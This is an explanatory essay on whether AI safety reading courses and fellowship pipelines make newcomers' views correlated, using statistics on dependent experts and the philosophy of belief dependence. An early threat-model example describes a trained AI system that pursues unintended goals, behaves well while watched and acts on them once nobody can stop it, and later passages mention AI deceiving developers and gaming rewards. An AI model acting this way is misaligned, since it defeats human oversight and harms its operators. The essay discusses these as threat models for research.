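# Shared reading curricula and fellowship pipelines as a source of correlated views among new AI safety researchers

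## How people enter AI safety research and why their agreement is in question

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Technical work includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities or behavior) and control (keeping a system safe to use even if it works against its users). Governance work covers laws, standards and company policy. Many newcomers now enter the field by a similar route. They take an introductory course, read the same texts and forums, and then do a fellowship, which is a funded research placement of several months under an established mentor. When people who arrived this way agree that a danger is likely, outsiders have to judge how much evidence their agreement provides.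 It provides less if they took the view from the same texts than if each worked through the question alone.

The answer matters outside the field. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study, examines how the AI safety community has turned shared moral claims into technical solutions and policy recommendations that may have lasting effects worldwide.

A threat model is an account of how AI could cause serious harm: what goes wrong, by what steps and why. For example, a company trains a system on tasks where seeming to succeed earns the same reward as succeeding. The system comes to pursue goals that nobody intended, behaves well while people are checking, and acts on its own goals once it runs so much of the company's infrastructure that nobody can stop it. Writing out the steps lets a critic accept one and reject another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set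 of 17 interviews with experts, treats takeover by misaligned AI as the field's traditional main threat. People in the field use the term "threat model" in their work. LASR Labs, a 13-week research program in London, advertises questions that tackle "concrete threat models".

A framing is the way someone sets up a question, including which options and risks they list. For example, applicants to the 2026 round of MATS, a large fellowship, ranked AI risks, and the program scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference ordering, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* Two applicants can disagree completely about the order while still considering the same list of risks.

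### The usual route

For a computer science student who has read something alarming about AI and wants to know whether it is true, the easiest place to start is probably a student group. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* is an eight-week reading group that covers forecasts of AI progress, the ways training can fail and current plans for making very capable systems safe. At the University of California, Irvine, AI Safety UCI presents its program as a first step toward a career in technical safety research. Someone who misses the meetings there can still be considered for membership by doing about half the readings alone or by completing a course from BlueDot Impact. The group evidently regards the two as roughly equivalent preparation.

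BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and calls its courses the main entry point into the field. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, divided between reading and writing alone and online discussion with about eight peers and a facilitator. BlueDot says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers and the heads of fellowships. It also lists eight programs to apply to next, including ARENA, LASR, ERA and MATS.

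Our student may attend a bootcamp to build stronger technical skills before a fellowship. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day residential camps for about twenty people. It looks for applicants who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course, and want to move faster toward a fellowship, a job or a project of their own. ARENA lasts four to five weeks in London and mostly teaches engineering. Participants build a small language model, train systems by reinforcement learning and write evaluations. ARENA reports that alumni have gone on to MATS, LASR and Pivotal, another fellowship. BlueDot, LASR and Pivotal all have space in the building where ARENA meets, so the student now works near the organisations that run both the introductory course and the fellowships that may follow.

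At MATS, fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks in a stream, which is one mentor's or team's research group. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes each stream as built around a shared research agenda. MATS points applicants to earlier programs in the pipeline, suggesting BlueDot for newcomers, ARENA for engineering, and SPAR, a program of mentored projects, for research experience. It also recommends the forum LessWrong for sharing ideas and getting feedback, and tells applicants they should already know the main AI risk models. A year earlier, MATS (2025) expected the people it accepted to finish the alignment course from AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot's earlier program, before training began if they had not already taken it. It also required a research plan that set out a threat model or risk factor.

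That requirement seems to have loosened. For summer 2026 the program required no prior safety experience, and for the autumn cohort MATS said it was looking for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook. But the earlier steps still help. In an internal review of its selection, MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organizations were the type most strongly associated with getting in. The easiest way to get one is to go through another part of the route.

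MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Some also return to teach. Jazon Szabo, for example, held fellowships at LASR and MATS and now leads discussions for BlueDot, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. The person who guides a student's first reading may have recently done the same reading.

These sources are all recruiting pages or internal reviews. They show only that people move from one step to another, and don't give the share of working researchers who took every step. Many people skip some steps. For example, MATS takes PhD students, policy professionals and mid-career engineers who may never have joined a reading group.

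### A dispute from 2020

People worried that AI safety researchers think too much alike before most of these programs existed. On 22 July 2020, a writer using the name KR posted *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. KR had noticed that people in the field tended to think outsiders were not worth talking to until they had absorbed the basic premises, roughly "all of Superintelligence and some of Yudkowsky". *Superintelligence* is philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines much smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote many of the early arguments that such machines would be hard to control.

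KR argued that if people must agree with certain texts to enter the field, it will be more homogeneous than it had to be. The more intellectual background its members share, the more likely they are to make correlated mistakes, which are errors they make together because of a common source. This would matter less in a mature subject, but KR thought that unknown unknowns dominate the future of AI. The work therefore consists largely of imagining possibilities, and people who start with the same ideas imagine similar ones. Someone who was introduced to the subject through "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself to superhuman ability very fast, will think differently from someone who has never heard of it. KR added that this may be true even of a reader who rejects the idea, since it can influence later intuitions.

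For an example of a shared mistake, KR turned to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who had argued that the classic case for a sudden leap in AI treated two leaps as one: the leap to human-level AI and the leap from there to superintelligence. People arguing for the second had assumed the first without saying so, which made a catastrophic jump look likelier than they had shown it to be. This is a fair example of an error that survived among people who had all read the same case. It is also an example of how shared reading can help, because Garfinkel found the flaw by knowing the classic arguments well.

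KR then raised the objection that most sciences benefit from making newcomers learn what came before. Biologists who quote Lamarck aren't taken seriously, and neither are people who derive their own physics from first principles. Without common reading, people would also lack shared concepts, which would make it harder for them to talk, and they would spend time rediscovering old ideas. KR answered that AI safety is younger than biology or physics and has fewer testable facts. A physics student who doubts the textbook can test it in the laboratory. In AI safety, KR observed, much of the progress on basic questions came when someone wrote a persuasive post about a way things could go and other people absorbed it.

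As a remedy, KR suggested an experiment in which economists, evolutionary biologists or machine learning researchers would think the problem through without first being taught the established concepts. KR admitted that this was "kind of dumb as presented". John Wentworth's September 2022 post "Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas", listed in the index of LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, raises a further difficulty. If its title is right, newcomers who skipped the reading list would still not be independent, because they would share the same beginner's errors.

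The commenters mostly disputed the premise. One wrote that many active researchers, perhaps a majority, knew the views of Bostrom and Yudkowsky but accepted only parts of them, and named Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano among others. In this commenter's view, people did not have to share Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's outlook to take part, though the field might still lack diversity. Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind and now, according to 80,000 Hours, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, offered a personal counterexample. Irving had started working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, and despite knowing about MIRI, whose approach did not appeal to Irving. Irving concluded that the field was less of a monoculture than KR suggested.

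Asked in the thread what arriving from outside had been like, Irving described bringing different tools, chiefly a feel for numerical algorithms and for how a method should behave when its errors are small but never zero. Irving said most of the classic arguments could easily be repaired to fit that way of thinking. Irving also volunteered that he had not held developed views for long before spending months in conversation with Christiano, which weakens the counterexample. A later comment suggested that such outsiders were rare, and Irving replied that part of the job was making more of them.

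Other evidence from the time supports the commenters. Asya Bergal, writing up interviews with researchers more optimistic than MIRI, found real disagreement about the risks. The interviews also produced an unprompted complaint that people were not engaging enough with one another's arguments, and many of the optimists said they did not understand MIRI's views well. So researchers held varied views but did less of the mutual criticism that would make that variety useful.

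The replies leave two gaps. First, they address conclusions, while KR's worry was partly about framing, and a person can reject Bostrom's conclusion while still working from his list of questions. Second, they concern people who entered the field before the present route existed. BlueDot dates its training from 2022, and MATS has trained most of its 446 fellows since KR wrote. Russell and Christiano's disagreement in 2020 is weak evidence about whether two people who finished the same course last spring disagree. The canon itself has lasted. In April 2026, the blog post *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety* proposed a long list of things for new researchers to read and play, in addition to the "classics" that the writer took for granted, including excerpts from Bostrom.

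The complaint has also persisted, and it now covers institutions as well as books. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few places can mistake groupthink for truth, and that research falls into a few clusters as a result.

### Two accounts of what the route does

On one account, shared curricula and fellowships make new researchers think alike. Entrants meet the arguments in the same order, from people who already accept them, and reach the same conclusions. Much of this agreement would be deference, which means adopting a view because someone else holds it. On a rival account, entrants learn what a threat model is and which ones others have proposed, then use those concepts to test the arguments for themselves. Each would end with an independent impression, which is the view a person would hold based on the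 arguments alone.

Graduates of the same course would all talk about takeover and oversight whether their route into the field gave them tools for thinking or made their views more alike, so their shared concepts are not evidence for either account. Mathematicians likewise share notation without necessarily deferring to each other. The difference would show in how graduates use the concepts. If the route supplies tools, they should be able to say which step of a threat model they doubt, and some should propose risks that the course left out. If it homogenizes their views, they will tend to repeat the same objections and the same replies, and they will not add to the list of risks.

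Probability estimates separate the accounts better. Suppose a group begins a course with estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from 2% to 60%. Homogenization predicts that the range will narrow toward whatever the teachers and texts favor. The vocabulary account predicts that estimates will move in both directions and that people will give different reasons for where they end up. A wide range across the whole field would not be enough to refute homogenization, because newcomers might be joining different clusters. *aog's Shortform* describes two influential ones. One, around MIRI and LessWrong, gives high odds of disaster and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other, around Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques alongside the AI companies. If newcomers simply adopted the view of whichever cluster trained them, the field would look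 divided even as people within each cluster converged. aog adds that most people within each cluster disagree on many important questions, which is some evidence against that simple picture.

The two accounts also predict different choices of research topic. If the homogenization account is right, entrants will crowd into the topics their readings and mentors favor, and move on together when those mentors do. If the vocabulary account is right, they will spread out across topics, and each will be able to connect a project to a threat model they would defend. This is the weakest of the tests, because people work on what someone will supervise and fund. At least one stream in MATS's *Summer 2026* program assigns the project direction, so a fellow's topic there may reflect only the mentor's opinion of what matters.

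### Taught or chosen

Even a clear finding that graduates think alike would not show why they do, because training and selection effects can produce identical cohorts. A training effect is a change in someone's views caused by a course, forum or mentor. A selection effect is similarity that arises because people who already held a view applied or were admitted to a program.

The report on ARENA's bootcamp of January and February 2026 shows signs of both teaching and selection in one set of surveys. Its 29 participants rated their confidence in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 on arrival and 7.0 at the end, which looks like the effect of teaching, even allowing for self-grading. Their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career rose only from 8.3 to 8.7. They arrived with nearly all of that confidence, as one would expect, because ARENA advertises in fairly narrow channels to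 reach people who know the field, and its first criterion for admission is how likely an applicant is to pursue safety over general AI work. If ARENA had surveyed them only on the last day, readers might have credited the bootcamp with their commitment.

Student groups see the same mixture. Organizers of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative report that almost all of their members who completed competitive fellowships, or seem likely to stay in the field, had shown interest early. They also say that changing someone's career plans takes frequent contact, and they recommend one-to-one conversations. Dropout is another form of selection. The group's technical reading cohorts finished at about half their starting size, and if those who left were less persuaded, those who stayed would agree more than the original group did, even if no one had changed their mind.

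How far to discount the agreement depends on whether it comes from teaching or selection. If a course taught the view, its graduates' opinions partly repeat the course's, so the quality of the course's arguments needs examining. If selection produced the agreement, each member may have reached the view independently, but the count leaves out people who considered the same arguments and left. Correcting for this means finding those people and asking why they left.

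When people go through several programs, the two effects also influence each other. For ARENA, the 8.3 that participants arrived with is a selection effect, but some of it may come from an introductory course they had taken the year before.

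## How much agreement counts for when people share sources

Suppose 100 people finish the same introductory course, then each estimates the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Most answer near 20%. If their errors are unrelated, the average should be much more accurate than a typical answer, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. If all 100 took the figure from the same reading, the average is just that figure, and an outsider would learn as much by asking one graduate. Real cohorts fall somewhere between these two cases.

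### The effective number of opinions

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied what a decision maker can learn from several sources whose errors are related. They showed that such a set of sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate the simplest version of the result, which applies when all the sources are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated:

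effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors. When ρ is 0, knowing that one person guessed too high doesn't help predict another's error, and when it is 1, everyone makes the same error. The effective number is how many people with unrelated errors would produce an equally precise estimate.

The formula comes from splitting each person's error into a part that everyone shares and a private part. The typical size of an error is measured by its variance, the average of its square, and ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Averaging n answers divides the private variance by n and leaves the shared variance unchanged. If one person's error has variance σ², the error of the average therefore has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With m unrelated opinions, the error of the average would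 have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. As n grows, the private part shrinks toward zero and the effective number approaches 1/ρ.

Now take the 100 graduates and suppose that ρ is 0.2. The effective number is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. The first ten graduates already provide 3.6 of that, and a cohort of any size would be worth less than 5. Clemen and Winkler described the upper bounds in their results as "remarkably low", and even small correlations have large effects:

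| People | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Limit | 20 | 5 | 1.7 |

Splitting the cohort helps more than enlarging it. Suppose two groups of 50 read different texts under different teachers, so that errors correlate at 0.2 within each group and at zero between groups. Each group counts as 50 / 10.8, or about 4.6 independent opinions, and the two together count as about 9.3, with the same number of people and no improvement in anyone's judgment. This gain depends on the groups being unrelated. If errors correlated at just 0.1 between the groups, perhaps because both had read Bostrom, the total would fall to 6.3.

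A single outsider can matter for the same reason. One person as accurate as each graduate, but with unrelated errors, would raise the original cohort from 4.8 to 5.8, which no number of further graduates could do. Broomell and Budescu summarize an earlier analysis by Hogarth, which similarly concluded that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be better than adding the one with the best individual record.

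### What the number leaves out

The formula applies to numerical estimates and assumes that the shared error is as likely to be too high as too low. An outsider who knew that a course always inflated estimates could correct for it. Clemen and Winkler concentrated on errors that follow a bell curve, which they thought was often a reasonable approximation. The formula also assumes equal accuracy and equal correlation, which is less realistic because some graduates know far more than others, and people in the same stream probably share more errors than people in different streams.

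The largest uncertainty is the value of ρ. Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. In another study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it would sell, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Where such figures describe judgments rather than errors, it would be a mistake to put them straight into the formula. Two perfect forecasters' judgments would correlate at 1, but they would have no errors to share. Nobody can yet measure the correlation of errors about AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the right answer, so the 0.2 is only an illustration.

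Broomell and Budescu modeled judges who each form an opinion by weighing a common set of cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices. How closely the judges agreed depended heavily on how strongly the cues were correlated. If two judges each rely on a single, different cue and their judgments contain no noise, their opinions correlate exactly as much as the two cues do. By analogy, one graduate may worry mostly about AI systems deceiving their developers and another about systems gaming their rewards. If both arguments depend on the assumption that training produces long-term goals, and that assumption is wrong, both graduates will be wrong for the same reason.

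Core readings can have the same effect. Suppose each graduate's estimate is based on ten equally informative texts, two from the course's core list and eight that no other graduate read. Two texts in ten are shared, so ρ is 0.2. The 100 graduates have read 802 different texts, about as many as 80 people would read if they had no texts in common. But the average of their estimates is only as informative as 4.8 independent estimates, because the two core texts make up a fifth of every estimate and therefore a fifth of the average. An outsider who asked the graduates for their reasons could weigh each text once and recover much of the information lost in averaging. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyzes the general problem of combining expert opinions that overlap because the experts share information.

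The graduates could also compare notes themselves. If they did so perfectly, all 100 would reach the same estimate, and ρ would be 1. The effective number would fall from 4.8 to 1, even though the shared estimate would be much better than any of the originals. So a low effective number is a reason not to count each graduate as a separate opinion, but it isn't evidence that the shared view is wrong.

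A course that raises ρ does not necessarily do harm. Suppose it halves the variance of each person's error by clearing up beginners' mistakes, but raises ρ from 0.05 to 0.2. A panel of ten graduates is then more precise than a panel of ten untrained people. With 11 members each, the two panels are equally precise. Above that size the untrained panel is more precise, and with 100 members its error variance is a little over half that of the graduates' panel. The untrained panel's advantage depends on its members having nearly unrelated errors, which is doubtful if Wentworth is right that most people start with the same few bad ideas. If ρ was already 0.2 before the course, the course improves panels of every size.

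### When one more believer adds nothing

The formula takes ρ as given. Philosophers have tried to work out what makes one person's opinion depend on another's, and whether a dependent opinion should count at all. These questions are about an outsider counting opinions, which is a separate issue from whether a graduate should doubt a belief because a teacher passed it on.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. Going with the majority is not a good rule when the majority is a guru and followers who believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them. Goldman compares this to a rumor, which gains no credibility when a second and third person repeat it, if they all accepted it uncritically.

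Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a mentor would accept a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The mentor's acceptance doubles the odds, so an outsider who started at 50% moves to 67%. Then one of the mentor's fellows agrees. The relevant ratio is now the probability that the fellow would follow the mentor if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if it is false. If the fellow always follows the mentor, the ratio is 1 and the outsider should stay at 67%.

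The same holds for a fellow who follows the mentor only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Occasional disagreement therefore doesn't show that a fellow's agreement is informative. The fellow has to be more likely to agree with the mentor when the mentor is right than when the mentor is wrong. If the fellow agreed with 90% of the mentor's true claims and 60% of the false ones, agreement would multiply the odds by 1.5 and raise the outsider's confidence to 75%, compared with 80% for agreement from a fully independent judge as good as the mentor.

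Goldman describes two ways a person can meet this condition. One is to reach the belief without relying on the expert, as a second eyewitness or a separate experimenter does. The other is to hear the expert's reasons, think of objections the expert never considered, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. According to the vocabulary account, courses and fellowships train people to do the second. If this is right, a person's agreement with an argument can still be good evidence for it even when they learned the argument from a mentor.

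Credentials don't solve this problem. Goldman notes that authorities consider certain methods and propositions fundamental, and certify trainees who have mastered those methods and know or believe those propositions. A reference from an AI safety organization may therefore partly reflect agreement with that organization. Goldman also allows that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other, so creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

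The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may treat experts as independent and add up their opinions. That default is hard to apply to people known to have taken the same course.

Two philosophers think Goldman discounts dependent opinions too heavily. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind the guru case is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Coady gives a qualified defense of going by the numbers, and in a later book argues, according to Danny Reviews' *What to Believe Now*, that the strength of experts' evaluation of one another balances their lack of independence. Coady does accept that a related problem, which economists call an information cascade, is a real danger. Suppose the first two people to read an argument announce that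 they accept it. A third, who has a private doubt, may reasonably conclude that two people are more likely to be right than one and announce acceptance too. Everyone who comes later sees three endorsements but has the evidence of only two readers, and never learns of the third reader's doubt, which might have been correct.

Jennifer Lackey, in a 2013 chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, goes further and denies that any good general principle exists for discounting dependent beliefs. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument with a logic exam in which Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite answer, and Chad copies Beth. On Lackey's view, Chad's agreement adds something if he checked Beth's reasoning or at least considered whether she was reliable, which Lackey calls autonomous dependence. If he merely parroted Beth, his agreement adds nothing, but he also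 formed the belief irrationally and is not her equal as a thinker, so there is no need for a special rule about dependence.

Barnett accepts much of this but offers a counterexample. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. Dawn judges a particular chicken female, and the millions judge it male. The millions are rational and accurate, and they may never have met. But an outsider should be no more confident in their verdict than in Dawn's, because applying the same method to the same bird millions of times amounts to trying it once.

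In Barnett's view, the value of agreement depends on whether an outsider could have predicted it. Chad's agreement with Beth adds nothing if it was certain, but it adds something if Chad might have noticed a reason to disagree. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, or about 83% of the time. If Chad copies her blindly, an answer they agree on is still 83% likely to be right. If Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, the figure rises to 91%. If Chad works alone and is as good as Beth, it rises to 96%. When two people have complementary skills and rarely make the same mistakes, their agreement is worth even more than that of two independent people.

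In Barnett's example, Chad tosses a coin to decide whether to copy Anna or Beth. Nobody can predict his answer, but it is worthless to anyone who already knows Anna's and Beth's answers, because it reveals only how the coin landed. Similarly, if a newcomer joins a pessimistic group instead of an optimistic one because it had a free desk, and then adopts its view, that view adds no evidence for someone who already knows what both groups think.

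When an argument has persuaded someone, Barnett would ask how likely that person was to accept it if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. A course could roughly estimate this by including an argument with a known flaw and counting how many participants accept it. If they accept it about as often as they accept sound arguments, their agreement with the rest of the syllabus adds little evidence beyond the syllabus itself. The result might differ by topic, since Barnett stresses that a person can depend on others for some opinions and not for others. Someone who defers on the date of human-level AI may have independently worked through the case for expecting AI deception.

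### Common causes and large majorities

Like Barnett's chicken experts, two students who never speak but have the same teacher do not influence one another. But if the teacher explains some topics well and others badly, Barnett points out, both students will tend to get the same problems right and the same problems wrong. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) examine more generally what happens to the "wisdom of crowds" when opinions have common causes besides the truth, such as misleading evidence, or the weather if sunshine makes jurors lenient.

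The classic argument for trusting crowds is the Condorcet jury theorem. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, and, given the correct answer, one person's vote must give no information about another's. Under these conditions, the probability of a correct majority rises toward 1 as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the independence condition rarely holds, because voters usually share influences other than the correct answer.

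They replace it with a weaker condition, under which votes are independent only once the correct answer and all the common causes are fixed. In "easy" problems, the evidence and circumstances point the right way, and each voter is right with probability p, which is above one half. In "hard" problems, the evidence misleads everyone, and each voter is right with probability 1 − p. For example, if a pregnancy test gives a false negative, the doctors looking at it face a hard problem, and asking more doctors to look at the same test makes a wrong majority more likely. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems that are easy.

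For example, suppose 80% of problems are easy and p is 0.7. One person is right 62% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 people is right about 75% of the time. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches a limit of 80%. If people who were each right 62% of the time voted independently, a majority vote of 101 people would be right about 99% of the time.

Larger groups do better in this model only if most problems are easy. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend that assumption by arguing that people who were usually wrong would notice their failures and start reversing their opinions. A weather forecaster gets that feedback every day, but someone who predicts that a future AI system will deceive its developers may wait years for it, so the defense is weaker in AI safety.

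Teaching can still help in this model. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013), a companion paper, concludes that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups", and that this restores the importance of deliberation and education. A course can make a hard problem easy for everyone who takes it by supplying a missing concept, or make an easy problem hard by supplying a bad assumption, in which case many of its graduates will be wrong.

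### Ten readers and one argument

Much of the agreement among new researchers concerns arguments rather than numbers, so this example uses an argument, with invented figures. Suppose an argument on a reading list has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw. Ten graduates check it separately. Each would report any flaw they found, and none would report a flaw that wasn't there. All ten accept the argument.

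If each graduate would catch a flaw 30% of the time, the chance that all ten would miss it is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. A sound argument would always pass, so the probability that an argument that passed is flawed is 0.028 / (0.028 + 1), or about 3%. The graduates' agreement is therefore strong support, even though all ten learned the argument from the same text and none is an especially sharp critic.

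Now suppose each reader would catch a flaw only 3% of the time. The chance that all ten would miss it is about 74%, so their agreement lowers the probability that the argument is flawed only from 50% to about 42%. In both cases, an outsider sees ten people who have read the argument and accept it.

Shared reading could move a group toward either figure. It raises the detection rate if, as with Garfinkel, knowing the classic arguments helps people find their flaws. It lowers the rate if the text leaves out the relevant objection, or if participants read quickly to prepare for a discussion in which everyone takes the conclusion for granted, because they may then understand the argument without checking it.

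The calculation also assumes that the ten have separate chances of noticing a flaw. Suppose instead that 80% of flaws are of a familiar kind, which each graduate has a 30% chance of catching, and the other 20% lie in a gap that the curriculum hides from all the graduates, so none would catch those. Each graduate still catches 24% of flaws on average. With separate chances at that rate, ten acceptances would reduce the probability of a flaw to about 6%. With the common gap, they reduce it only to 18%, and no number of additional graduates could bring it below about 17%. Shared reading therefore does the most damage when it hides the same gap from everyone, since a larger group would compensate if people overlooked different things.

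After ten graduates have accepted the argument, an eleventh is unlikely to find a flaw. Any remaining flaw has about a 90% chance of being in the gap, and an eleventh acceptance lowers the probability of a flaw by less than half a percentage point. An outsider who would catch 30% of flaws of either kind would lower that probability to about 13%. Even an outsider who would catch only 5% would be slightly more useful than another graduate. The economists and biologists whom KR wanted to set to work without the canon would therefore be worth asking even if they were not very good at finding flaws.

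## Whether learning a view from one's teachers is a reason to doubt it

The effective-number formula helps an outsider decide how much weight to give a cohort's agreement. It is little help to a graduate of the cohort who holds the shared view and can argue for it, but suspects she would argue against it if she had had different teachers.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was in this position. He chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, and later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. An analytic sentence, such as "Ophthalmologists are doctors", is true because of what its words mean, whereas the truth of a synthetic sentence, such as "Ophthalmologists are rich", also depends on facts about the world (both examples are from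 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, 2003).

Students at both universities knew the same arguments. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), Cohen admitted that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. According to *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016), he thought the two universities equally good and chose Oxford mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts.

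As an argument, the worry runs roughly like this:

1. Cohen accepts the distinction because he studied at Oxford. At Harvard he would have heard the same arguments and rejected it.
2. Where he studied has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.
3. It is irrational to keep a belief after learning that it depends on something with no bearing on its truth.
4. So it is irrational for Cohen to keep accepting the distinction.

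The third premise would make too many beliefs irrational. Most people's religious, moral and political convictions depend partly on where they grew up. Cohen, who had a strongly political upbringing, worried about his own egalitarianism for this reason, but he also observed that we don't normally consider such convictions irrational. Rejecting the premise altogether is also difficult, because some influences, such as brainwashing, clearly should make a person reconsider. Boot calls the argument fallacious in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply to Cohen's work of the same title. Cohen himself suggested setting such "morose meanderings" aside.

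The puzzle would remain even if Cohen had never deferred to anyone. He could have worked through both sides himself, and studying at Oxford might still have affected which arguments struck him as strong. A newcomer to AI safety has the same problem even if she carefully separates her own impression from her mentor's.

### Twins and a coin

Suppose Ines and Tomas are twins with the same computer science degree and no opinion about AI catastrophe. They toss a coin to decide which of them will go into AI safety. Ines takes an introductory safety course and then a fellowship, and Tomas joins a machine learning group whose members think catastrophe is far-fetched. They send each other everything they read. Two years later, Ines puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Tomas puts it at 1%.

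This is a puzzle only if both people have done the same reading. Real entrants seldom have, so their obvious first step is to trade reading lists. If Ines's estimate drops to 8% after a month with Tomas's papers, much of the gap came from a difference in evidence, and she has already dealt with that part. Cohen's problem concerns the gap that remains.

The quickest way to dismiss this worry comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Vavova quotes. If your reasons for a belief are good, you can count it as luck that your upbringing led you to them. Ines and Tomas would each look over their own arguments, find them convincing, and be glad the coin landed as it did. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence against their own reliability. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt the belief,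 even though she has learned nothing about Maine.

### Whether the coin adds anything to the disagreement

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a belief whose cause is also a good reason for it. He thinks a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Cohen's years at Oxford, by contrast, caused his belief but are not a reason for it. According to White, such a cause gives a person reason for doubt only if it reveals something else that does, such as disagreement among equally capable people.

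So the coin toss adds nothing to what the twins already knew. Ines knows that someone as able as she is has read the same papers and thinks the danger is small. Each twin should give the other's opinion the same weight as any equally informed colleague's. If Ines has already lowered her estimate because many machine learning researchers disagree with her, she shouldn't lower it again on realizing that she could easily have been one of them. Philosophers dispute the separate question of how far disagreement should move either twin. Some think people should suspend judgment when an equal disagrees, and their critics reply that anyone who did so would have hardly any important beliefs left.

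Vavova doubts that disagreement fully explains why learning a view from one's teachers can be a reason to doubt it. If a dictator brainwashed everyone in the same way, nobody would disagree, but everyone would still have reason to worry on finding out. Similarly, if every machine learning group adopted Ines's course, there might be no Tomas to argue with her, but any bias in the course would be just as strong. White anticipates such cases with a version of Cohen's story in which Harvard has no graduate students, though any it had would reject the distinction. He grants that Cohen should still worry, and attributes the worry to the disagreement those students would have had. But someone could disagree with any belief, so White needs a way to tell which hypothetical disagreements matter. Vavova offers the simpler explanation that disagreement and irrelevant influences are both evidence of error,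 and that a person can have either one without the other.

### Falling short of one's own standards

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, asks how the school influenced its students' views. In one version of the story, Harvard and Oxford teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at each apply them less strictly to local experts. Harvard students overlook defects in the arguments of W. V. Quine, who attacked the analytic-synthetic distinction, and Oxford students do the same for P. F. Strawson, who defended it. A student who learns this should become less confident in his view of the distinction, because he has probably reasoned badly by his own standards.

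Elga compares the student to a pilot who has calculated that her plane has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The pilot then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment while the person feels fine. She should stop trusting her calculation, even if she did it perfectly. Elga suggests, not very seriously, that if graduate school has the same effect, incoming philosophy students should be warned about it.

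The twins may both be in the pilot's position. Suppose each believes that one should accept an argument only if every step has support. Ines accepted one weak step because her facilitator and everyone else in the discussion did. Tomas dismissed the whole argument because people in his lab joked about it at lunch, and he never worked out which step was wrong. Elga's advice to both is to be less confident in their conclusions. For Tomas, this means being less sure that the danger is small, so his estimate of it should probably rise.

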